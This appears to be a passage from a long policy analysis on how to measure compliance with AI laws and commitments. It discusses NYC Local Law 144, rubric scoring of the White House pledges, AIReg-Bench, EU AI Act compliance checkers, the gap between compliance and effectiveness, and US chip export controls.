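*Null Compliance* recommends extending the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives to the result. Employers would then have less discretion to decide that they are exempt, and outsiders would no longer need to know how a hiring manager uses a score to tell whether the law applies. The study also recommends a common public repository for audit reports. That would make the numerator easy to count, but an employer missing from the repository would be as hard to classify as one with no report on its website.

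Requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool would help more. Failing to declare would then be a breach in itself, and a false declaration would give the agency something definite to investigate. The drawback is extra paperwork for many employers that use no hiring software.

The city might not need a new law to get an estimate. *Null Compliance* says that Local Law 144 gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed and rarely used. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the agency can use that power under Local Law 144, it could ask a random sample of 200 employers what software they use and how they weight its scores. Their answers, if accurate, would estimate *s* to within about seven percentage points. The agency could also ask these employers for their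 audits and calculate the compliance rate directly.

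## Scoring compliance by degrees

Calculating a compliance rate requires a yes-or-no answer for every case. This is easy to get for paying a parking meter and takes some effort for a duty to post an audit on a website, but many duties in the EU AI Act do not have a clear yes-or-no answer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. Article 50 requires providers of image generators to mark their output reliably as far as this is technically feasible, taking account of the state of the art. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the same evidence shows compliance with any of these duties, and the right answer may change as the technology does.

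Open wording lets one duty fit very different companies. Anti-money-laundering rules have for years required banks to establish who their customers are, while leaving each bank to work out which checks are adequate for the risk, as de Koker and Casanovas (2024) explain in *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*. The AI Act has the further problem of being new. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIReg-Bench* that lawyers assessing high-risk systems have neither court rulings on the text nor finished technical standards to guide them.

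A court would still have to decide whether the company had met its duty. Researchers who cannot wait for a ruling use scores instead, but the same score can mean different things. A score of 0.7 might mean that a company meets seven of the ten items on a list, that it takes somewhat longer than it should to fix a fault, or that its lawyer thinks it has a 70% chance of winning if the regulator sues.

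### From non-compliance to over-compliance

*Towards a Formal Framework for Partial Compliance of Business Processes* (Lam, Hashmi and Kumar, 2020) formally defines partial compliance. Its examples are invoices and loan applications, but the method would work for an AI duty. An assessor scores each aspect of a task, such as its timing or quality, from 0 to 1. Experts choose a minimum, *S*, and a margin, Δ. A score below *S* is non-compliant, a score from *S* up to *S* + Δ is partially compliant, and anything higher is fully compliant. With *S* at 0.6 and Δ at 0.3, a score of 0.5 is non-compliant, 0.7 is partially compliant and 0.95 is fully compliant.

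Lam and colleagues also use the term for a breach that is later corrected. In their example, a customer has 15 days to pay an invoice but pays after three weeks, adding the interest and penalty required by the contract. A provider that published its training-data summary a month late would be in a similar position. It would have broken Article 53 for that month, but a regulator might reasonably treat it better than a provider that never published one.

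The scores depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the company. When an assessor can only choose "low", "medium" or "high", Lam and colleagues convert "medium" to 0.67 by default, but to 0.50 in their example of a custom scale. With the minimum of 0.6 used above, switching to the custom scale would move a company from partial compliance to non-compliance without any change in its behaviour.

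Other grades describe how a company approaches a rule. Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, in *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems*, list over-compliance, strict, literal and partial compliance, and non-compliance. They want to measure these grades, but *A Three Steps Methodological Approach to Legal Governance Validation* (2024), a position paper on the same method, leaves the metrics for later. The list also doesn't define literal compliance. The term most naturally means doing what the words of a rule require while disregarding their purpose. For example, an employer complies with Local Law 144 in this way if it audits its hiring software, publishes results showing a strong bias and keeps using the software.

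De Koker and Casanovas have a neighbouring category, *liberal compliance*, which tests the limits of the law and which some compliance officers would not accept as compliance. *Over-compliance*, at the other end of their scale, means going well beyond what the law requires or staying very clearly within its limits.

Over-compliance can do damage. In a 2011 study of South African banks, researchers asked compliance officers why their banks did not use the simpler identity checks that the law allowed for basic accounts, which were meant mainly for people on low incomes. One reason was that, where a regulation was unclear, officers designed procedures to satisfy every reading a regulator or court might adopt. Others feared penalties or thought that the regulator would not tolerate mistakes. De Koker and Casanovas see some of the same pressures behind banks' later decisions to close the accounts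 of whole groups of risky customers, which can push those customers into using unmonitored cash.

The New York employers who stopped using hiring software because of Local Law 144 may be a mild case of the same thing. A scale that stops at 100% cannot show this, since a company that does just enough and one that does far too much both score 100%.

### A rubric for the White House pledges

The most common way to score AI companies is with a *rubric*, a list of items and the evidence needed to earn a point for each. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one to the eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The paper splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as "external red-teaming" (having outsiders attack a model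 to find its weaknesses). It draws its evidence from each company's own publications up to the end of 2024.

A company got a point if the search found enough evidence that it had done what the item described. It got zero if there was too little evidence or none.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A little of that gap comes from the rubric, because companies earned the point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum.

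Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is generous, because two people who each gave points to a random half of the items would agree about half the time. The 75.6% figure is therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the 117 disputed scores by discussion.

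Some items were so vague that almost any constructive step could count. Companies had promised to protect children, for instance, without specifying how. Meta earned that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers deliberately gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against the commitment. This kept the scoring consistent, but it means that harmful actions don't lower a company's score.

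The scoring has a bigger problem with items that hardly applied to a company. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, the highest average for any commitment. But eight of the 16 companies received full scores because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged about 84%. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, a commitment that Wang and colleagues accept was a poor fit for signatories that largely do not develop models. A company could therefore gain points for having no audio or image models and lose points for having few weights to protect. Lam and colleagues would leave inapplicable items out of the average in both cases.

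The study gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one can be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three items, so the average could not have been above 21%.

There is also some doubt about what the companies had promised. The September 2023 text covered models more powerful than the best one each company had already produced. On a literal reading, a company that never built a stronger model had promised very little. The researchers sensibly avoided this problem by scoring each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, but this may hold some companies to commitments that had not yet taken effect for them.

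### Six items out of ten

Suppose a rubric has ten items. Company A has published evidence that it meets six of them and does not meet a seventh, but it has published nothing about the other three. Company B has published everything, and meets seven items but not the other three.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Items met | 6 | 7 |
| Items shown not to be met | 1 | 3 |
| Items undisclosed | 3 | 0 |
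| Score if undisclosed items count as failures | 60% | 70% |
| Score if undisclosed items are left out | 86% | 70% |
| Possible share of items really met | 60–90% | 70% |

Company B scores higher than company A if undisclosed items count as failures, but lower if they count as missing data. Nobody outside company A can tell which ranking is correct, because A may meet anywhere from six to nine items.

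Leaving out undisclosed items rewards companies for hiding failures. If company B took down the pages that reveal its three failures, its score would rise from 70% to 100%. Counting undisclosed items as failures would keep B at 70% either way, which makes it the better rule for a public ranking. But this gives the lowest score consistent with the evidence, and readers are likely to mistake it for an estimate of the company's actual compliance.

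Wang and colleagues scored an item as zero if the company had disclosed nothing about it. OpenAI's 83% therefore means that the company showed it had met 25 of the 30 items, and Apple's 13% means that Apple showed this for four. Readers cannot tell from the headline scores how many of Apple's other 26 items were real failures. The researchers published a reason for every score, so somebody could separate the zeros for real failures from those for missing information and report a range for each company.

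### Does a rubric reward talk?

One objection to such a rubric is that it measures how much a company publishes about itself. A careful company that publishes little could easily score below a careless one that publishes a lot. Wang and colleagues concede much of this. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. They also accept that describing security measures in detail could help an attacker.

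They reply that the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They add that using only the companies' own documents treats them all alike and lets each one improve its score by publishing more. On secrecy, they note that at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for weight security. Others could presumably do the same without helping thieves.

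These are good reasons for companies to publish more, but a disclosure score still does not measure whether companies kept their word, which is the question in the study's title. The study comes close to saying this when it recommends that future commitments require companies to report what they have done in a form that outsiders can verify.

One alternative is to ask the companies directly, as MIT Technology Review did in 2024, a year after the first signatures. Six of the seven original companies answered, and Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with the magazine's. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both sets of findings rely on information from the companies.

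The complaint has less force when a score is meant to measure disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking that Wang and colleagues used as the model for their method, has 100 items on what developers reveal about the data, computing power, capabilities and use of their models. A company that publishes nothing is not transparent, whatever it does in private, so zero is the correct score.

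This point applies more strongly to scores of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. A rubric can check whether a framework names its risks, sets limits and assigns responsibility, but full marks would show only that the company had made thorough commitments on paper. In September 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released three models without the risk tiers that its framework promised. Scoring the framework alone would not have revealed such a failure.

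### Testing the product

Researchers can check compliance with some duties by testing the product instead of relying on what the company publishes. For example, they can generate an image and look for a visible label and for hidden marks in the file. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig did this in 2025 for 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. This contrasts sharply with the 92% average for the White House signatories. The samples differ, but the evidence does too, because a company cannot pass a product test by having no image model or by announcing that it supports a labelling standard.

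The test showed how ready the industry was, not its rate of compliance. The AI Act's marking duty did not apply until August 2026, so a provider that left its images unmarked in 2025 was not yet breaking it. A test can also miss a mark. Some companies use hidden watermarks that only their own software can read, so an outsider who finds nothing may be looking at an unmarked image or using the wrong detector.

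Researchers can test models as well as their output. COMPL-AI, an academic tool, links principles in the AI Act to *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and turns a model's results into compliance scores. The scores are evidence of how the model behaves, but someone has to decide how well each one represents a legal duty. Many of the Act's duties also concern the provider, and testing a model can't show whether the company has a working risk management process or whether anyone with authority supervises the system once it is in use.

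### Invented files and real lawyers

For duties like these, assessors read technical documentation. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system, which helps to explain the interest in giving the job to language models. AIReg-Bench tests how well models do it.

Companies rarely publish such documentation, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, invent it. The model first described systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, job hiring and exam proctoring. It then received one article of the AI Act and planned whether and how the system should violate that article. Finally, it wrote an extract from the provider's documentation to fit the plan. The researchers used five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They produced 120 extracts and steered a third of them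 towards compliance.

Six people with legal training rated the extracts, with three raters for each one. They chose a number from 1 to 5 for how *probable* it was that the system complied, rather than marking the extract as compliant or non-compliant, because the researchers regard compliance as partly a matter of judgement. A 3 therefore means that the rater was unsure, not that the system met half of the requirements. Averaging these ratings with rubric scores would mix doubt with partial compliance.

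The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. One rater was much harsher than the rest and another more lenient. Without those two, agreement would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept them to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results. The raters disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one lawyer rated 1 and the other two rated 5.

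Ten language models then did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median of the three human ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with an agreement of 0.863, and was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 extracts. This is a strong result, since always answering 3 would have put a model within one point of only about 54% of the individual human ratings. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624. It was more lenient than the lawyers on 54% of the extracts and stricter on fewer than 2%, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to catch violations.

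Gemini's agreement with the lawyers can't be compared directly with their agreement with one another, because the middle of three ratings is steadier than any single rating and so easier to match. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but even a high score on this kind of test would show only that a model agrees with the lawyers. If one lawyer answers 1 and two answer 5, a model that answers 5 matches the majority, but nobody knows whether the majority was right.

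The larger limitation is that the systems don't exist, so the raters and the models could judge only whether a document described a lawful system, not whether the description was true. A real provider might describe careful human oversight that nobody carries out. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also write their documentation to score well with an automated assessor. AIReg-Bench is good evidence that language models can apply the Act to stated facts much as lawyers do, at least when the facts come from another language model.

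### Twelve compliance checkers

A small company checking its compliance is more likely to use a free website than a frontier model. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) identifies 45 such tools and examines 12 in detail, including one from the European Commission. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse technical material. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

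Only the two chatbots use AI. Most of the others use a decision tree or a fixed list of questions, so AIReg-Bench's encouraging results do not apply to them.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, each meant to fall under a different part of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- a provider of software that screens CVs, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a chatbot, which has transparency duties
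- a provider of a general-purpose model
- a business that uses a spam filter, which carries minimal risk
- a model built only for research, which is outside the Act

Tao and colleagues answered the eight questionnaires for each scenario, which produced 48 reports. Most reports gave a level of risk and a list of duties. Many did not establish whether the user was a provider or used somebody else's system, although the duties depend on it. Advice on next steps often just repeated the legal text. The checkers were better at sorting systems into risk levels than at covering data governance, robustness and cybersecurity, the duties that would require a company to build something. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful only for early orientation, and that relying on them could give companies a false sense of compliance.

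Two reviewers judged the tools and settled their differences by discussion, but the study does not report how often they disagreed. The test also favoured the checkers, because researchers who knew the Act answered their questions. A shop owner who misunderstands a question will get a report that is confidently worded but based on a wrong description of the shop's system.

Checkers also go out of date. The study's background section still gives August 2026 as the date when most of the remaining duties apply, although the July amendment postponed those for high-risk systems. A tool with the old dates would wrongly flag a maker of CV-screening software as already in breach.

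### Duties that nobody can measure yet

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose going much further than a questionnaire. They argue that AI systems change too fast and are too complicated for people to assess by hand, so software will have to assess them continuously. (Marino also led the work on AIReg-Bench.) In their design, an "Inspector" checks the system for violations and a "Mechanic" repairs them, perhaps by removing errors from a dataset or retraining the model. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no violation.

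If the Inspector reported only a compliance score, such as 72%, the Mechanic would not know what to repair. Marino and Lane therefore want the Inspector to identify the faulty component and the provision it violates, for example a particular dataset and the paragraph of Article 10 on errors in data. A human manager can also do more with a list of four unmet items than with a score of 60%.

The Inspector also needs complete, current and trustworthy information, but trustworthy information may be out of reach for now. A provider may train its model on data that an outside supplier will not let anyone see. Checking a claim about data without access to the data is called *remote attestation*. Marino and Lane describe it as an open problem, though researchers are trying several methods. Until one of them works, an assessor can record what the supplier says about its data, but not whether the data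 meet Article 10.

For other duties, the facts are available but the standard is missing. A provider can measure that its CV-screening software ranks candidates correctly 94% of the time. Until a technical standard, a regulator or a court settles whether 94% is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, measuring it more precisely will not help. Marino and Lane want the Inspector to be highly accurate, above all in not passing systems that break the law. Checking its accuracy requires a correct answer, and in AIReg-Bench three lawyers given the same document could not always provide one.

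Software may well take over the checks that have clear answers, such as whether logs exist or a summary is up to date. For checks without clear answers, an accurate scorecard would list the item but leave its score blank. A zero would imply a breach that nobody has established, and omitting the item without comment would make the score look more complete than it is.

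## When rules are followed but miss their aim

For most of its history, international whaling law had an almost perfect compliance record. Governments set the catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted, so whalers had little reason to exceed them. As Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out, the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. An assessor could have given nearly every whaling country full marks while the whales disappeared. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures.)

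The whaling quotas had high efficacy, because whalers kept to them, but no effectiveness, because they did not protect whales. *The Social Working of Legal Rules* (Griffiths, 2003) calls the behaviour a rule brings about its *direct effects* and the social consequences of that behaviour its *indirect effects*. Driving on the right is a direct effect of a rule that requires it. The resulting fall in accidents is an indirect effect, which is the kind lawmakers usually care about.

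Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses "effectiveness" more narrowly to mean the desired change in behaviour that a rule causes, because so many other things influence the underlying problem. The whaling quotas were ineffective even by this easier standard, since whalers caught about as many whales as they would have without them.

A rule can also work while many people break it. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act. But the government estimates that the number of days a year on which the city exceeded the federal ozone limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999. Raustiala gives the Act part of the credit but accepts that other factors may have helped.

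Similarly, most American drivers exceed speed limits on motorways, but when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% within months. The old limit had apparently kept a few drivers below that speed. However, most of the new speeders came from other states, and some may have chosen Montana because it had no fixed limit.

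### Allott's three reasons

Allott (1981), in *The Effectiveness of Laws*, blames lawmakers more than lawbreakers when laws fail, and gives three reasons for failure. The first is poor communication. Statutes use language most people cannot understand without a lawyer, and legislators rarely check whether people have received the message. The second is conflict between a law and the society it governs. Ethiopia's Civil Code of 1960, largely borrowed from France, purported to replace all customary and religious law, but most Ethiopians had still not heard of it when the empire fell. The third is weak implementation, as when Britain passed masses of vehicle regulations without employing enough inspectors.

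Harsher penalties may not reduce crime. Kenya raised the punishment for highway robbery from a minimum prison term to life imprisonment and then death, and robberies kept increasing. Allott takes this as evidence that a law can only persuade. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because robberies might have increased even faster without the harsher penalties.

All three problems can affect AI rules. An employer may never have heard of a duty to audit its software, may think the duty is pointless, or may know that nobody will check. These problems explain why people do not comply, but they do not explain what happened to the whales. Allott tests a law by whether it fulfils its purpose, but measures this by "the degree of compliance", so the test misses laws that everyone follows but that do not work. Such a law fails because its makers were wrong about what the required conduct would achieve.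 New York's Local Law 144 could fail in this way because it requires employers to publish bias audits but not to act on them.

Allott also proposes that every new law should include a date for reviewing how it has worked. This would be useful for AI statutes if the reviewers looked at results as well as compliance.

### An orchestra that plays easy pieces

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make similarly few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

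Governments choose which treaties to join and seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so a high compliance rate may mean only that a treaty required little. The rate doesn't measure what Downs and colleagues call the *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty, was shallow by this standard. It required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

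Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating, so Downs and colleagues expect them to need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but penalties in trade law have grown stronger as the rules have become more demanding, as the model predicts. Some deep arms treaties of the late Cold War are exceptions because they had no strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties. This is plausible, but almost any exception could be explained away by questioning what a state would have done without the agreement.

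Their target was the *managerial school*, which holds that states mostly intend to comply and that breaches usually come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Chayes and Chayes, its leading members, knew about the whales but still thought compliance could be "a fair first approximation surrogate for effectiveness", because governments normally choose obligations that they expect to reduce the problem. They also defended treaties that begin with modest obligations. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation and research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required states to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 states agreed to phase them out completely.

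Downs and colleagues reply that most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the Protocol may have recorded what producers already planned. That is a good reason not to credit the early obligations with those cuts, but it does not show that a shallow start was a mistake, since the early agreements may have made the later phase-out easier to negotiate. The managerial defence depends on whether the obligations become more demanding.

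In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, so their compliance with this central promise is almost no evidence that it worked. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no such frameworks and published them in February 2025, just before the agreed deadline. The timing suggests that the promise affected at least when they published.

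For companies that already had a framework, California's SB 53 is more likely to change behaviour through its newer demands, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Scores for keeping the White House pledges also don't show whether the pledges changed behaviour, because a company earned a point for doing what it had promised even if it had always done it.

### How much harm the rule removes

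Suppose 90% of companies comply with a safety rule, 80% would have done what it requires anyway, and the required conduct cuts the harm a company causes by 20%. The rule has changed the behaviour of only 10% of companies. If all companies would otherwise cause equal harm, the rule removes 10% × 20% = 2% of the total. Crediting the rule with the conduct of every compliant company would give 90% × 20% = 18%, nine times too much.

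In general, a rule removes a share of harm equal to (*c* − *b*) × *e*, where *c* is the compliance rate, *b* is the share of companies that would have done what the rule requires without it, and *e* is the share of harm that the required conduct prevents.

| Invented rule | Comply (*c*) | Would have done so anyway (*b*) | Reduction in harm (*e*) | Harm removed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates common practice | 90% | 80% | 20% | 2% |
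| Asks for something new | 50% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Requires useless conduct | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The rule that half the companies follow does four times as much good as the one that 90% follow, but a regulator judged by its compliance rate would have reason to prefer the easier rule.

The calculation assumes that all companies would cause equal harm, but those that act only when a law requires it may be the most careless. If the 10% whose behaviour changed would have caused 30% of the harm, the first rule removes 6% of the total. The calculation also leaves out costs and side effects, such as companies moving a risky activity somewhere the rule does not apply.

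### What companies would have done anyway

Researchers can estimate the compliance rate by counting, and technical studies may show how much good the conduct does. The middle figure, *b*, is harder to estimate because it depends on what companies would have done without the rule. Asking them is unreliable, since they may want to say they would have behaved well anyway.

A better method is to compare companies that a rule binds with similar companies that it does not. Suppose the share that test their models for a certain danger rises from 60% to 90% among bound companies, and from 55% to 75% among the others. Without the rule, the bound companies would presumably also have improved by 20 percentage points, to 80%. This 80% is the estimate of *b*, and the remaining 10 points are the estimated effect of the rule. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

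The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years. It also fails if the rule influences companies that it does not bind. A developer might follow a Californian rule everywhere because keeping two sets of procedures is expensive. The comparison group would then improve because of the rule, and the study would underestimate the rule's effect.

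The EU AI Act may provide what Raustiala calls a natural experiment, in which one important condition changes for some people and not others. Its high-risk duties apply to hiring software from December 2027 but to AI in regulated products only from August 2028. Researchers could compare the two groups during the eight months between these dates, although the systems differ and many product makers will prepare early. They would need to start collecting data well before December 2027, because companies will start changing their behaviour before the deadline.

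There are too few frontier developers for this kind of statistical analysis. Researchers can instead compare what each company published or did before and after lawmakers proposed a rule, and look for changes that match the rule's specific requirements. This can distinguish a company that rewrote its procedures from one that only changed the title of a document, though it doesn't give a precise value for *b*.

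### Chips that never reached China

US export controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, have failed in two ways. Smugglers have evaded them, and lawful use has undermined their aim of holding back rival militaries. Smuggling is a failure of efficacy, at least when officials do not catch the smugglers.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work from incomplete evidence, including press reports. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. That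 figure covers only the trade that reporters could trace.

Even an exact count of smuggled chips could be misleading. Suppose manufacturers sold 3 million advanced chips worldwide in a year and smugglers took 140,000 of them to China. Less than 5% of the chips would have been smuggled, which would suggest good compliance. But if Chinese companies had only 560,000 comparable chips from other sources, smuggled chips would make up a fifth of their supply, and that share is more relevant to the aim of the controls.

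Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use these chips legally. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not simply buy the chips, but it could rent computing time on them from a Malaysian data centre that belonged to someone else. The seller, the data centre and the customer could all comply while a Chinese laboratory trained its model on hardware that the controls were meant to deny it.

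A new rule has closed much of this gap. Chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster, writing on the day of publication, states that the rule took effect at once, on 19 November. It is a more reliable source on this point than Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which reported that the rule would take effect after 90 days.

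The rule also addresses smuggling by adding licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Many American-owned businesses are exempt. Better inspections could help stop diversion, but the government had to change the law to stop renting, because renting was lawful.

Officials at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had seen the problem earlier. In January 2026 they began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of an eligible chip. As a condition, BIS required applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries, and buyers to screen their customers for unauthorised access.

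The January change could improve compliance without bringing the controls closer to their aim. If a Chinese buyer can get a licence for an H200, it has less reason to smuggle one. Smuggling would fall and the compliance rate would rise because the rules were easier to follow, even if more American chips reached China than before.

### What the chip controls have achieved

In May 2025, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang called US export controls on AI chips a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has an interest in this conclusion because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but the concern is reasonable, since rules that slow Chinese AI for a few years could leave China with a stronger chip industry later.

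Supporters of the controls cite interviews with Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is good evidence that the controls made chips harder to get, but weaker evidence that they held back DeepSeek's models, since a shortage can also push engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

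The effect of export controls on chips is the difference between the models Chinese companies built and those they would have built if they had been free to buy any chip, so strong Chinese models alone don't settle whether the controls worked. Smuggling and renting chips overseas make that difference harder to judge. If a laboratory trained its best model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, that shows the controls were easy to avoid, but not that the laboratory could have done as well without the chips.

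Researchers could learn more from the November rule by comparing laboratories that relied on overseas data centres with those that mostly used chips in China, before and after the rule. If the first group's training runs became smaller or its releases slower, the rule would be the likely cause, although sales under the January policy might make the result less clear. The effect on China's military would still be unknown, since armed forces seldom publish what they do with AI. Outsiders therefore cannot directly measure progress towards the official aim, and the best available evidence concerns chips and models.

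### Is a law's aim a matter for science?

Some sociologists think it is a mistake to measure laws against their aims. In *The Boundaries of Legal Sociology* (1972), Black argued that science cannot show whether a law is effective, because calling it effective requires a value standard that science cannot supply. Researchers who compare law with an ideal such as "due process" may present their own politics as a finding. Black wanted sociologists to explain how law behaves and leave its evaluation to others.

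Black concedes in a footnote that studies of effectiveness are "perfectly feasible" once someone has introduced a goal and defined it adequately. For example, a researcher can take reducing discrimination in hiring as the goal of Local Law 144, say how to measure it and report the result. People who think the law should have a different goal can still accept that result, because the researcher has measured progress towards a stated goal without claiming to prove that the goal is good.

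The objection is stronger when the stated aim is vague. If the AI Act is meant to foster trustworthy AI, then surveys of public trust, counts of accidents and tests of accuracy could each lead to a different conclusion about whether it has succeeded. Whoever chooses among these measures is partly deciding what the law is for. Researchers should therefore name the measure in their conclusions, for example by reporting that accidents fell rather than that the Act has made AI trustworthy.

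Black's criticism influenced Griffiths, who makes a different objection. He thinks researchers can develop a general theory of why people follow rules, but not of what happens when they do. Whether driving on the right prevents crashes depends partly on engineering, while the effects of fishing rules depend on biology. Griffiths also criticises researchers who treat a law as a tool that works unless something goes wrong. He thinks they should start with the people whose behaviour the law addresses and ask what difference it makes to them.

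One of his examples is organ donation in France, where the law presumes that patients consent unless they have refused, and gives their families no veto. But intensive care doctors work closely with families and will not remove organs if the family objects. Lawmakers had misunderstood the setting in which doctors would apply the law. The same could happen with the AI Act's duty of human oversight if the person supervising a hiring tool has hundreds of applications to process and a manager who dislikes delays.

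This is good advice about where to look, but it does not rule out studying a law's results. Finding out whether a law on hiring software has reduced discrimination requires knowledge of hiring and software, not a general theory of all laws.

### Little evidence on outcomes

Almost no studies examine whether compliance with AI statutes achieves their aims. Most of the evidence on Local Law 144, the oldest of the main examples, concerns whether employers published audits, which does not show whether hiring became fairer. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models for only four months.

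Time alone will not show whether a law against rare disasters works. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year without SB 53 and 0.5% with it. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe would then be about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

Less serious incidents are more common and would provide more data. But SB 53's reporting duty could raise the recorded number of incidents even if the real number fell. To find out whether it fell, researchers would need data that does not depend on the new reports, such as incidents that victims or outside security researchers discover.

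## What numerical thresholds do in AI rules

SB 53 can reduce risk only through the developers it binds, which are those that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That number is a scope threshold, whereas the four-fifths in the American hiring rule is a pass threshold. Officials and researchers may also want a *regime threshold*, meaning the share of companies that must comply before a law as a whole counts as followed. The AI Act, SB 53 and Local Law 144 do not contain one.

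A provider whose model crosses the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes on extra duties, which it may then meet or neglect. Crossing the threshold doesn't itself break a rule or pass a test. A provider that stays below it normally doesn't have those duties, so it can't comply with them or breach them.

About 98% of the impact ratios that *Null Compliance* collected from hiring audits were at least 0.8. This figure does not measure compliance with Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum ratio and the figure leaves out every employer that published nothing.

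### Counting operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most are floating-point operations (FLOPs), mainly additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Engineers can estimate the total in two ways.

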